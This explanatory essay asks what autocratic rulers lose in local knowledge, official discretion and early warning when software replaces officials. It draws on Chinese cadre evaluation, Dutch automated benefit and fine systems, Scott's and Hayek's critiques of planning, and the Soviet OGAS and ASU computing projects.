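# Loss of Local Knowledge and Discretion When Autocracies Automate Administration

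## What could an autocrat lose by replacing officials with software?

Automating administration means giving software work that officials would otherwise do, such as assessing taxes, spotting offences, paying benefits and deciding who may board a train. Governments of every kind do this, mostly to save time and money. In an autocracy, a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, automation might also reduce the rulers' dependence on large numbers of officials whom they have good reason not to trust.

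Soviet economists hoped to run a planned economy on computers. In China, police use cameras to fine drivers, courts put debtors on electronic blacklists, and during the Covid-19 pandemic cities used coloured codes on people's phones to decide who could enter a building. The newest candidate for replacing officials is the AI agent, a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision.

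The usual objection to replacing officials with software is that officials supply things a ruler needs, which would be lost without them. Whether that is right depends on what officials are thought to supply and whether they actually supplied it.

### Why rulers distrust their officials

Social scientists describe the ruler's difficulty as a principal-agent problem, in which a superior (the principal) has to get a better-informed subordinate (the agent) to act in the superior's interest. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a paper on governments that delegate tasks to AI, sets out the standard assumptions. The agent's actions materially affect the outcome. The principal cannot watch the agent at work and has to infer performance from results. Both know the rules and pursue their own ends within them. So a minister who sees that a county's tax receipts have fallen cannot tell,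 as the collector can, whether the harvest failed, the collector was idle or the collector stole the money.

Idleness and theft are the familiar abuses, and local governments can steal as well as individual officials. Zhao (2016), who surveyed 20 townships in ten Chinese provinces, describes township governments that could keep farmers' reforestation subsidies by counting them toward the farmers' taxes and fees. (China abolished its agricultural tax in the mid-2000s, so the fieldwork is probably much older than the publication date.) Officials can also send false reports. Wallace points out in *Juking the Stats* that when the centre (the top leadership and central ministries) judges local officials by performance figures, it often has to get the figures from those same officials.

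Officials can also defect, which worries autocrats most. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a study of Russia in 2017 and 2018, found evidence that officials at odds with the regime let anti-government protests go ahead when they could hide their defiance by claiming that nobody could have controlled the crowd. They did so more often when they knew more than their superiors. The political scientist Gehlbach describes a model in which the ruler's own agent threatens the regime, so the ruler has to decide whether to recruit one at all.

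Rulers have other ways of dealing with these problems. *Governing Local Bureaucracy in a Centralized State* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a centre that can leave local affairs to an agent with better expertise, supervise that agent, or take over. Rulers can also let citizens monitor local officials, since citizens know them better than a distant government does. *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues) uses this to explain why an autocracy would introduce local elections. But elections weaken the ruler's control, because an official who answers to voters has no incentive to carry out unpopular orders from above.

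Software seems to let an autocrat take over without that drawback. Unlike officials, it has no relatives to enrich or career to protect, and it records what it does. It is also easy to replace. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay about the Trump administration and the US civil service, contrasts the huge job of firing and replacing tens of thousands of officials with the ease of swapping one AI system for another.

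Niu (2026) doubts that the principal-agent problem goes away. Drawing on the history of imperial China, Niu argues that a ruler who governs through AI-mediated advice keeps formal authority, but the effective power to govern shifts elsewhere because the ruler cannot verify what the system delivers. Niu calls this "chancellorization". Failures may become harder to see but no less common.

### Three claims inside one objection

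One recent version of the objection comes from the political scientist Anastasopoulos, in European Center for Populism Studies' *AI May Transform Populism by Mobilizing Highly Skilled Workers*: AI systems work from past data and statistical averages, whereas a human official can judge the individual case, so automation will serve typical people well and unusual people badly. That is one strand. The full objection contains three claims, which these invented examples illustrate:

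- Officials have local knowledge. A village head knows that a household with six names on the register is really one grandmother, because everyone else has left for the city.
- Officials bend rules that do not fit. A township inspector lets a widow go on selling dumplings without a licence, because the fee is more than she earns in a month.
- Officials warn of trouble. A county leader tells the city government that villagers who lost their land to a developer are planning to march.

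To bend rules, officials need discretion, which is the room to choose among actions, including not applying a rule. Research on street-level bureaucracy, the agencies whose front-line staff decide individual cases, starts from the fact that these choices shape policy in practice. Political scientists use the terms selective non-enforcement and forbearance for cases where officials deliberately leave a rule unenforced against some people or at some times.

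Any of the three claims can be false while the others are true. An official may know a great deal and report none of it. Zhao found that county and township leaders all knew that assessment scores depended on a township's relations with its assessors, but pretended not to. An inspector may bend a rule for a bribe while knowing nothing about local conditions. A clerk from another province who only counts petitioners at the gate could still send a useful warning. Automation could therefore deprive a ruler of one of these services and leave the others intact, and the ruler would not lose a service that officials were never providing.

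### Local knowledge, tacit knowledge and where the knowledge goes

Discussions of this subject often conflate local and tacit knowledge. Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about particular people, places and circumstances. Tacit knowledge is what a person uses but cannot fully put into words or data fields, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in the 1960s by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

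Local knowledge and tacit knowledge overlap, but they are not the same. An official may know that the road to a certain hamlet floods every June, which is local knowledge that anybody can type into a form. A veteran tax inspector's feeling that a set of accounts is false is tacit, and it would be just as useful two provinces away. Sensing from the mood of a meeting that a particular village is not going to pay takes knowledge that is both local and tacit. The difference matters because a better form, a sensor or a telephone hotline could record the flooded road, but none of them will capture the inspector's hunch. However, machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules, have made tacit knowledge less of a barrier than it was for older software.

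Officials can use local knowledge on the spot or report it upward. An official who knows that the harvest has failed can quietly put off collecting a levy, which keeps the county calmer without the ruler ever learning why. Or the official can report the failure to the province, which can then send grain. The best-known arguments about what planners cannot see, those of the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist James Scott, mainly concern knowledge used on the spot. Early warning, by contrast, requires information about discontent, disaster or policy failure to reach the centre in time for it to act. Proof that officials lied to the capital would therefore badly weaken the claim about early warning but barely affect the claim about knowledge used on the spot.

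### The Chinese ladder

Most of the evidence on automated administration under autocracy comes from China, where party-state officials are called cadres. The figures below for the formal tiers come from the *China Statistical Yearbook 2025* (2025). Those for the lowest level count the villages and urban communities that have a Party organisation, and come from Chinascope's *CCP Membership Surpasses 100 Million, Grassroots Party Organizations Reach Full Coverage Nationwide* (2025), a summary of official statistics.

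| Level | Units in mainland China, end of 2024 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | Party leadership and ministries in Beijing |
| Province | 31 | Also autonomous regions, and four cities with provincial rank |
| Prefecture | 333 | 293 of these are cities |
| County | 2,846 | Also urban districts and smaller cities |
| Township | 38,712 | 9,118 of these are urban subdistricts |
| Village or community | 486,326 villages, 121,270 communities | Below the formal state |

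Township-level units are the lowest formal tier and have about 36,000 people on average. They are divided into villages and communities. Village heads are technically not state officials, since villagers elect them, but salaries, training and formal evaluation have made the post more like an official's job since the mid-2000s.

Local governments accounted for 85.7% of China's general public budget spending in 2024, according to the yearbook, so the Chinese state does most of its work through people the central government never meets. A rule for county-level governments has to work in places of very different sizes. Caixin Global's *What China Can Learn From the American County* (2026) lists 10,600 residents in Aksai, in the north-western province of Gansu, and roughly 2.05 million in Puning, on the south coast.

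In China, each Party committee appoints, promotes and dismisses the senior officials one level below it, and judges them largely by targets. *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Edin, 2003) describes how this worked in townships, drawing on some 150 interviews in 12 counties, mostly on the prosperous coast, between 1996 and 1999. Township leaders signed performance contracts with the county that divided their targets into three grades. Soft targets counted for little. Hard targets, usually economic, decided bonuses and helped with promotion. Priority targets carried a veto, so a leader who missed one lost the credit for everything else that year.

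In one Shandong township, the hard targets for industry were 700 million yuan in output, 830 million in sales and 54 million in profit. Family planning and social order carried a veto everywhere. In one Zhejiang county, an embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence that caused a death, or a demonstration of more than 50 people triggered the social-order veto. Counties then ranked their township leaders, and one county praised the top 15% and shamed the bottom 5% at a public meeting.

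Township leaders complained to Zhao that veto targets led directly to falsified results and took little account of special circumstances or problems left by their predecessors. One county Party secretary said that management had become more rigid than under the planned economy. So officials were already under considerable pressure not to use local judgement before any software arrived. The centre has also deliberately limited officials' local ties. A traditional rule of avoidance keeps leading cadres from serving in their native place, and Edin describes counties regularly rotating them between posts. If leading cadres are outsiders who will soon move on, their deputies and clerks and the village heads presumably hold much of the local knowledge.

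Which targets matter most is less clear than the contracts suggest. MERICS's 2026 briefing *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* cites a meta-analysis of more than 60 studies in which promotion was most closely linked to economic results and hardly at all to social stability. This is consistent with Edin's veto targets if missing one ruins a career, meeting one earns nothing, and most officials meet them.

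In February 2026, China's central leadership launched a five-month campaign to correct officials' ideas of what good performance means. Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) lists data manipulation and vanity infrastructure among the campaign's targets. According to Xinhua's *Recalibrating officials' understanding of governance achievement* (2026), Xi Jinping had already criticised some localities for chasing trends "irrespective of local conditions". His criticism casts doubt on the assumption that officials put their local knowledge to use.

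### What would count as evidence

The objection is about the ruler's losses, which can differ from the public's. Software that wrongly bars a man from the railways harms him, but it harms the autocrat only if it causes unrest, reduces output, or forces the government to back down. A long list of stupid or cruel automated decisions would therefore not by itself show that automation hurts the autocrat.

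The clearest evidence that automation loses local knowledge would be cases where a system failed because it missed facts that the officials it replaced had known and acted on. Replacing officials who knew such facts but did not act on them would not be a loss of this kind.

It would be evidence that rule-bending served the ruler if cameras or software began applying an unchanged rule more strictly and protests, business closures or a suspension of the system followed. The evidence would point the other way if the old exemptions had gone mainly to people who could pay for them, or if the public liked uniform rules. There is some sign that the public does. In The China Project's *The CCP's search for legitimacy in legality*, Yale law professor Taisu Zhang describes survey experiments in which urban Chinese respondents judged state actions such as censorship, fireworks bans and the regulation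 of street vendors more legitimate when they were based on law rather than fiat, even when the law gave respondents no rights and no economic benefit. Zhang also sees the centre pressing officials to follow written rules more strictly. However, a vendor may react differently to an actual fine than to a survey question.

Automation has weakened early warning if the centre used to learn of riots, epidemics or failing policies sooner from its officials than it later did from data. It also matters whether the warnings came from officials or the public. Edin cites a study in which 80% of the clues to misconduct by cadres came from the public's letters of complaint. Too many complaints could lower a township leader's score, which gave the leader a reason to stop them from reaching higher levels.

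In each case, the fair comparison is with how officials in the same state actually behaved under the incentives they had. Evidence from democracies helps with narrower questions, such as whether software leaves front-line staff less room for judgement. It is a weaker guide to what an autocrat would lose, because a democratic government hears about software failures from newspapers, courts and voters as well as from its own staff.

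## What happens to discretion when software decides cases?

Most research on this question starts from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, which is about teachers, police officers, lower-court judges and welfare workers in the United States. Lipsky argued that their daily decisions and routines add up to the policy that citizens actually get, whatever the legislature intended.

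### Why front-line officials have discretion

Lipsky thought that the number of rules had little effect on how much discretion officials had. Most welfare departments had encyclopaedic, constantly changing regulations, so staff could apply only the most basic ones consistently. The law gave police officers so many grounds for arrest that they could not act on every offence they saw in a working day. Officials therefore had to choose which rules to apply. Some situations, such as a potentially violent encounter in the street, are also too complicated for written instructions. In others, such as sentencing, people want the official to respond to the individual.

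Officials also have too little time for each case. Teachers with large classes and welfare workers with huge caseloads cannot treat everyone individually, so they ration their attention, take shortcuts and sort people into types. At best this lets them treat the public reasonably fairly, but it can also lead to favouritism and stereotyping. Managers often tolerate shortcuts that break the agency's rules, because the work would not get done otherwise.

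Lipsky's account only partly supports the idea that discretion is the use of local knowledge. Officials sometimes use discretion to judge individual cases and sometimes to get through their workload. Lipsky still thought that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines, but government offices in the Netherlands had already begun to do so.

### Dutch student grants and speeding fines

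Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed two Dutch services through computerisation and described three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge each case and computers at most keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through electronic forms and decision trees that largely determine the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases and the people who design it have the discretion.

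Originally, the officials who awarded student grants knew most of their applicants. They sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing, or asked the dean about their progress. When a student's parents were shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, the officials estimated the family's income. They could also be arbitrary. Girls might get less than boys because they could sew their own clothes, and one head of department refused grants to students he had seen arriving by car.

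The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating one step required standard input from the step before, so the office had to put more and more of the assessment into fixed categories. By the early 1980s, officers did little except press a button to accept the computer's output. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers. After another reorganisation around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too.

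Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge dealt with those who had not paid. Under the 1990 system a camera photographs the number plate, as cameras now do in China, and a central agency's computer sends out a fixed fine. A driver can appeal to a prosecutor, though few do. The prosecutor could once lower the fine if a speed sign was missing, but the new law does not allow it. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

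These organisations lost hundreds of caseworkers, though a few moved to the department that handled objections. The system-level agency mainly employs designers and legal specialists who maintain the software, managers who oversee production, and help-desk and complaints staff.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to "decision factories", large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under legal rules. Automation is easiest where the law has an "if this, then that" form and the agency is centralised. They leave open whether teaching, nursing and policing will change in the same way. Their description fits a Chinese township official calculating a subsidy, but not one talking two families out of a feud.

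### One application in three offices

Suppose a student's father owns a shop that made a good profit last year and burned down this spring. The student grant is meant for families who cannot pay, but the rule bases it on last year's income, so the student gets nothing. The family and the rule are invented, but the process is modeled on the Dutch grant office's.

| Step | Street-level | Screen-level, after 1986 | System-level |
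|---|---|---|---|
| Applying | The student contacts an officer who may already know the family | The student posts a form that has no box for a fire | The student fills in an electronic form that has no box for a fire |
| Establishing income | The officer estimates it and can ring the student | A clerk types in last year's figure | Software takes last year's figure from the tax office |
| Deciding | The officer decides and a superior signs | The computer refuses the grant | The computer refuses the grant |
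| Objecting | The student can argue with the officer or the superior | An appeals officer reads the case if the student objects | An appeals officer reads the case if the student objects |
| First official who could notice the misfire | The officer, before the decision | The clerk, who cannot change the result | The appeals officer, after the refusal |

In the street-level office, an official with the power to help could hear about the family's fire before refusing them. That official might still have refused, and might have been the one who objected to students with cars. After full automation, only the family knows about the fire, and the student has to realise that objecting is worthwhile.

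Having an official approve the computer's proposals may not help much. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research on expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to a case. These systems improved the legal quality of decisions when they covered the whole decision, but staff made most of their errors where the support was incomplete, because they relied on it too heavily.

### Errors that travel between agencies

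*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes two newer Dutch cases. Computers decided 77% of child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. Officials received the rest, mostly because the software had flagged possible fraud or because a case had an international side that the databases did not cover. Since a fraud filter looks only for people who may be cheating the state, it would probably not send the family with the burned-down shop to a human reader, however absurdly the rule treated them.

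These agencies also use one another's decisions. The tax office determines a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits. A birth registration triggers a child benefit application, and the result prompts another agency to start preparing a supplement. An early mistake can lead to wrong decisions in offices that have never dealt with the person.

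An automated decision can be hard to correct. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn, and could only add a note that it was wrong. The software had grown over many years, and even the technical experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of it.

### When nobody foresaw the case

*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) is about cases that nobody anticipated, unlike a fire, which a designer could have thought of and given a box on the form. It uses "street-level algorithm" for software that makes decisions directly about people and so decides how a policy applies to a particular case.

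An official who meets a new kind of case can recognise that it is new, think about what the rule is for, and settle on an interpretation before deciding. A classifier, a program that has learned from past examples how to sort cases into categories, places the new case on one side of a boundary it has already learned, sometimes with high confidence. It can improve only if someone reports the mistake after the decision and the developers retrain it. Alkhatib and Bernstein call this a "loop-and-a-half delay", and by the time it ends the software may have repeated the mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

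Alkhatib and Bernstein's clearest example comes from YouTube, where software decides which videos can earn advertising money. It labelled videos by transgender people as sexually explicit. Some creators found that a video could earn money again after they removed only the word "transgender" from its title. Developers learn of such errors when creators appeal or attract press attention, and YouTube eventually apologised. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would prevent these errors, because the way people talk keeps changing and unusual combinations of circumstances stay rare however much data a company collects.

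The contrast somewhat overstates how much officials reflect. They can do so, but the overworked staff Lipsky described often sorted people into types, much as a classifier does. The contrast also reflects the software of 2019. Language models can now reason about an unusual case before answering, and researchers have begun to test how their judgements compare with people's.

### Does discretion move or disappear?

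Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the designers, who have to decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. In the student finance system, designers coded the travel expense rules according to their own interpretation, which an administrative court later rejected. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues thought the designers' freedom had grown. The agency that collects traffic fines kept a small group of developers in a separate building and let them propose new applications. Data analysts had also gained influence by looking for patterns that suggest whom to investigate or how to nudge people. Managers still had to approve the changes.

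Some discretion also stays at the front line, where it is harder to see. Administrative Law Matters, a site on public law, describes Jennifer Raso's research on welfare offices in Ontario, Canada, where caseworkers kept room for judgement through creative data entry and notes in free-text boxes. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of observation at a child welfare agency, found that caseworkers did extra "repair work" around the agency's algorithms.

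Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, collect cases in which software affected discretion in different ways. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility checks for social assistance and left caseworkers more time for clients. Swiss employment offices gave caseworkers a score for each client's employability, which nudged them towards the easier clients. In Brazil, location data and dashboards let commanders of the environmental police track their officers, which gave superiors more control.

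*Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) measured how software affects the discretion of officials who still visit people. It surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, who check places such as restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. Some inspectors entered what they had seen into a system called INSPECT, which produced a verdict, and they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The researchers sent a questionnaire to all 1,153 inspectors who made site visits and analysed the 549 complete answers, 82 of them from INSPECT users.

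They expected users to feel less free, and therefore to apply rules more strictly and pay less attention to circumstances and to other people's views. The results only partly agreed:

- Users did report a stricter, more legalistic style (standardised coefficient 0.10, where 0 means no relationship; p = 0.044).
- They also reported taking more account of the views of others, such as fellow inspectors, which was the opposite of the prediction (0.11; p = 0.065).
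- Explaining rules and weighing mitigating circumstances showed no clear difference (0.06; p = 0.28).
- Users felt slightly less discretion (−0.09; p = 0.069), but this did not explain the differences in style.

Only the first result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The inspectors also reported their own behaviour, and they were not randomly assigned to use INSPECT, so users may already have differed from non-users. The minister stopped the system's development in April 2019 because of its cost and poor project management. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that software that proposes a verdict stops inspectors from noticing circumstances on a visit. The student grant office, by contrast, had also removed the visit.

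Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI to support or automate choices that officials would otherwise make. They recommend automating tasks that need little judgement, such as issuing parking tickets, and using AI to advise a human on less structured ones. They expect artificial discretion to handle more cases at lower cost, with less variation and less corruption. They also count greater control for elected politicians as a benefit, since there are fewer officials in between, and an unelected ruler would presumably value that control even more.

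The claim that discretion moves is therefore right about the power to choose but misleading about knowledge. The caseworker decided for a particular student and could ask about the shop, while the designer decides for everyone with the same database entries and will not hear of the fire unless somebody reports it. An autocrat might accept this loss of knowledge because a few hundred designers in the capital are easier to watch than officials in every county. But if technical staff cannot find the decision rules in their own software, the ruler will have trouble checking the designers' work. Niu raises a similar concern about AI advice that a ruler cannot verify.

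### Who tells the designers?

Dutch designers learn about errors partly because outsiders can force agencies to address them. Agencies must by law consider formal objections. Citizens can challenge an administrative decision in court without a lawyer, and a court threw out the travel expenses rule. Parliament has investigated failed government computer projects. Bovens and Zouridis wanted more safeguards, including user panels, published decision rules, and hardship clauses that let an official depart from the standard result. The existing safeguards do not make the Dutch system reliable. Zouridis and colleagues found that political control of government software was still quite limited, and that agencies tended to treat individual citizens' interventions as a disruption.

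No comparable study follows the same change in an autocracy, so the difference has to be inferred. People there can often still complain to the agency or petition a higher office. But if judges, newspapers and any ombudsman answer to the same leadership as the agency, no outsider can make the designers reconsider. A complaint may also have to pass through the officials it embarrasses, as in the Chinese townships Edin studied.

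This affects the ruler because the old caseworker could correct the student's grant without telling anyone. After automation, the same correction requires the family's information to reach the designers, which depends on honest reporting upward. Local officials may have been bad at both correcting errors and reporting them, but they could correct errors even without honest reports.

The ruler may not care about one student. Errors that affect many people matter more, and software produces them more readily than officials do because it applies the same mistake everywhere at once. Such errors are also easier to see from the capital than thousands of different local ones. A ruler who finds out can order a single software change that takes effect across the country, without waiting for a court or retraining inspectors. The danger is greatest when errors hurt enough people to cause anger but appear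 in the agency's data as correctly processed cases.

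## What did planners and Soviet computers fail to see?

The evidence people usually cite for the value of local knowledge predates automated decisions and comes from large state plans that failed disastrously. Scott collected the best-known cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) and tried to explain why these well-meant schemes failed.

### Four conditions for disaster

Early modern rulers knew very little about the people they taxed. Scott cites research on seventeenth-century France, where no community paid more than a third of the main land tax assessed on it. The crown made up the difference with forced loans, the sale of offices and soldiers billeted on towns. Over time, officials made society legible, putting it into a simplified, standard form that a distant office could count. They gave people permanent surnames, surveyed landholdings and standardised weights and measures.

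Scott does not object to this. Public health and poor relief need such records as much as policing does. In this account, a full-scale disaster takes four things together:

- The state can simplify and reorder society, because it has made society legible.
- Its leaders believe in "high modernism", an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society scientifically. They tend to judge a farm or a city by whether it looks orderly from above.
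- The state is authoritarian and willing to force the design on people.
- War, revolution or economic collapse has left society too weak to resist.

These conditions explain why a state tries such a plan and why nobody stops it. The plans fail because they leave out what Scott calls metis, a Greek word for knowledge that comes only from practical experience, such as a farmer's sense of when a particular field is ready to sow. The simplest illustration is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers can almost halt a factory by doing exactly what the rulebook says, because production depends on improvisations that nobody has written down. Metis covers both local and tacit knowledge, so the book's examples do not always show which of the two a plan destroyed.

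### Spruce, grain and villages

German forestry is the book's model case. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much timber they could cut each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They hammered a nail of the matching colour into every tree, and the nails left over showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then worked out the volume of wood in a standard tree, and foresters compiled tables that let them estimate the yield of a whole forest without leaving the office.

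The foresters then changed the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, usually Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first crop took around 80 years to mature and was very profitable. The second grew badly, and production fell by 20 to 30% within two or three generations of pure spruce. According to Scott, the first crop had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and removing dead wood and undergrowth stopped the soil from renewing itself. Storms and pests also did more damage in a forest of identical trees.

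Peasants lost grazing, firewood and medicines, and their knowledge of how to use the old forest lost its value once the forest was gone. But no peasant or forest guard had the knowledge that would have saved the timber, since scientists still do not fully understand the soil processes involved. The old forest's variety had protected everyone from the effects of this ignorance, and the foresters destroyed it. Consulting local people might have preserved that variety by accident. The rulers who approved the scheme benefited from it, and the damage to the timber came about a century later.

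When Soviet collectivisation began in earnest in 1929, peasant households had knowledge that planners lacked, because they knew their own plots and animals. The state merged the plots into collective farms, decided what they would grow, took a large share of the grain and deported many of the more successful farmers. Those who remained still knew a good deal, but they no longer made the decisions and gained little when the farm did well. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, quotes the book's judgement that new archival evidence has made the high estimates of the death toll, around 10 million, more credible.

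The result was less clearly a failure for the ruler. Scott concedes that collective farms worked well for Stalin as a way to take grain and control the countryside. The economic cost was large but came later. By the 1970s the Soviet Union was a major grain importer, though its territory had once exported grain on a huge scale.

Tanzania under Julius Nyerere, a one-party state, moved about five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. Nyerere wanted to bring them schools, clinics, clean water and tractors, which are hard to provide to scattered homesteads. As DeLong summarises the account, officials put many villages beside all-weather roads, on unfamiliar or unsuitable land. Much of what the farmers knew was about the land they had left. They now lived too far from their fields to guard the crops against pests, and crowding helped cholera and livestock diseases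 to spread.

Human officials carried out all of these plans, and most of the wasted knowledge belonged to peasants. So the presence of officials does not by itself protect local knowledge. Scott argues that the Tanzanian policy was less destructive than it might have been because the state was weak and peasants smuggled, fled and dragged their feet. That is a reason to worry about better enforcement, whether by software or by more diligent officials.

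### Hayek's version of the argument

Friedrich Hayek had made a more general case half a century earlier, when he argued against central planning of the economy in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Deciding how to use resources would be a problem of pure logic if one person had all the relevant facts, but those facts are always scattered among many people. One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and another knows of a ship about to sail half empty.

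Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey local facts to the capital, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what is best to do. Circumstances also keep changing. He concluded that decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot", who also needs to know something about the rest of the economy and can learn it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

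DeLong complains that Scott barely acknowledges how much of this Hayek had already said. But Scott disagrees with Hayek about the remedy, because he thinks large markets also flatten local differences by reducing quality to quantity.

Hayek's argument gives an autocrat only a limited reason to keep officials, because a ruler who lets farmers and firms respond to prices benefits from their knowledge without any official having it. China's leaders have done this for much of the economy since the 1980s. Officials' knowledge matters more for judgments that prices can't guide, such as whom to excuse from a rule or which village is close to revolt.

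### How far do these failures generalise?

Scott chose cases that failed, so we cannot learn from the book how often simplifying plans fail. DeLong asks why it opens with German forests when it could have described English farmers of the agricultural revolution, who learned through systematic experiment which crop rotations kept land productive. Other simplifications have succeeded. The kilogram is equally useful everywhere, and smallpox vaccine protects herders and clerks equally well. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, although vaccinators had needed local people to tell them where the cases were.

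Scott's theory partly answers this objection. He condemns only plans that leave no room for practical knowledge, and he accepts that the same planners can do good where they have to negotiate with organised citizens. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, accepts the diagnosis but finds no convincing alternative in Scott's book. Farrell points out that modern life depends on standards and statistics, and that few people, including peasants, want to go back.

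The successes suggest that a uniform plan tends to work when what it acts on is also roughly uniform, as human immune systems are, and to fail when soils, families or factories differ in ways that affect the result.

It is hard to know how much of the damage came from ignorance and how much from force. Soldiers who take a village's seed grain will cause hunger however well they know the village. Scott treats authoritarian power as one of the necessary conditions for these disasters, so his cases cannot show what legibility would have done without it. Coercion explains why Tanzanian farmers had to live by the road, but the poor harvests there came from the wrong soil and the long walk to the fields. Force and ignorance also reinforce each other, because people who are afraid of the planners do not correct them.

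### Glushkov's network

An obvious reply to Hayek's point about statistics is to record every machine and every tonne of tin separately instead of lumping them together. That was unrealistic in 1945, but by the 1960s Soviet scientists were proposing something close to it.

They drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The Soviet press had denounced it as a capitalist pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but by 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. The historian Slava Gerovitch (2015) recounts in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* that an adviser to President Kennedy warned in 1962 that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage".

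Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, led the most ambitious project, known by its Russian initials, OGAS. It would have connected the country's factories, ministries and planners. The historian Benjamin Peters, in the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), describes it as a real-time network for managing all the information flows in the command economy. According to CIRSD's essay *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still have set the plan, and computer models would have helped it balance supply and demand in advance. One design had 200 regional computer centres, 2,500 centres for branches of industry and 22,000 smaller ones.

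Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, on 1 October 1970. According to the New East Digital Archive, the Party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the premier Aleksei Kosygin had promised their backing, but neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan. His ministry was a rival of the Central Statistical Administration, which stood to gain from a network that carried economic data. He recommended simpler uses of computers, such as the systems that controlled lights and music in hen-houses to increase egg production. The Politburo did not fund the national network.

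OGAS survived as a slogan and an official programme. The Party congress of 1971 approved the concept of a huge computer network linking all the major units of the economy, according to *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a contractor's report for the CIA. By 1987, however, relatively few enterprise computers were directly connected to a ministry or regional network. The political scientist Conyngham, in *Technology and Decision Making* (1980), still called OGAS the most important large effort of the past decade to improve control of the Soviet economy. It had become the technological substitute for the failed economic reforms of 1965, which were supposed to give factory managers more freedom. Soviet leaders preferred improving the centre's information to letting people on the spot decide, but they did not build most of the network meant to supply that information.

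### What Soviet industry actually built

The computer systems that ministries and factories did install were called ASU, for "automated management system". The same CIA study gives the fullest count. The state spent about 1 billion roubles on them in 1966–70 and 6 billion in 1976–80, and planned to spend 11 billion in 1981–85. By the end of 1985, official statistics listed 3,672 systems for managing enterprises. The country had about 44,000 industrial enterprises, so fewer than one in ten had such a system.

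Planners had hoped that the systems would calculate the best use of a factory's workers, machines and materials. Instead, most of them collected and processed accounting data, and staff often had to retype the same figures for each operation. The CIA study concluded that computers had mainly automated existing practices without changing management much. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book, does mention local gains from linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits.

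In 1981–85, Soviet industry installed about 520 systems a year to control physical processes, such as the temperature in a furnace, and about 180 a year to manage enterprises. The whole explanation may be that a furnace is easier to model than a factory. But process-control systems also got their data from instruments rather than from people with a reason to misreport it, and they didn't take power away from directors.

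### Weak machines, rival ministries and false figures

The Soviet Union was short of computers. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). The Moscow institute meant to design the national system received its first machine in 1967, four years after it opened, and put it in a local school because the institute had no building of its own. In the mid-1980s, according to a *Fortune* article that CNN (1985) republished, the leading Soviet models were copies of mainframes that IBM had stopped making six to ten years before. Factories also had to send data over a poor telephone network or pay for dedicated lines.

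Better computers would have helped with the arithmetic, which is formidable. A plan has to provide enough of each product for final users and for the factories that use it to make other things. This means x_i = d_i + Σ_j a_ij x_j, where x_i is the output of product i, d_i is the amount that goes to final users, and a_ij is the amount of product i needed to make one unit of product j. A plan for 1,000 products has a million values of a_ij, and a plan for a million products has a trillion, although most are zero because most products are not used to make most others.

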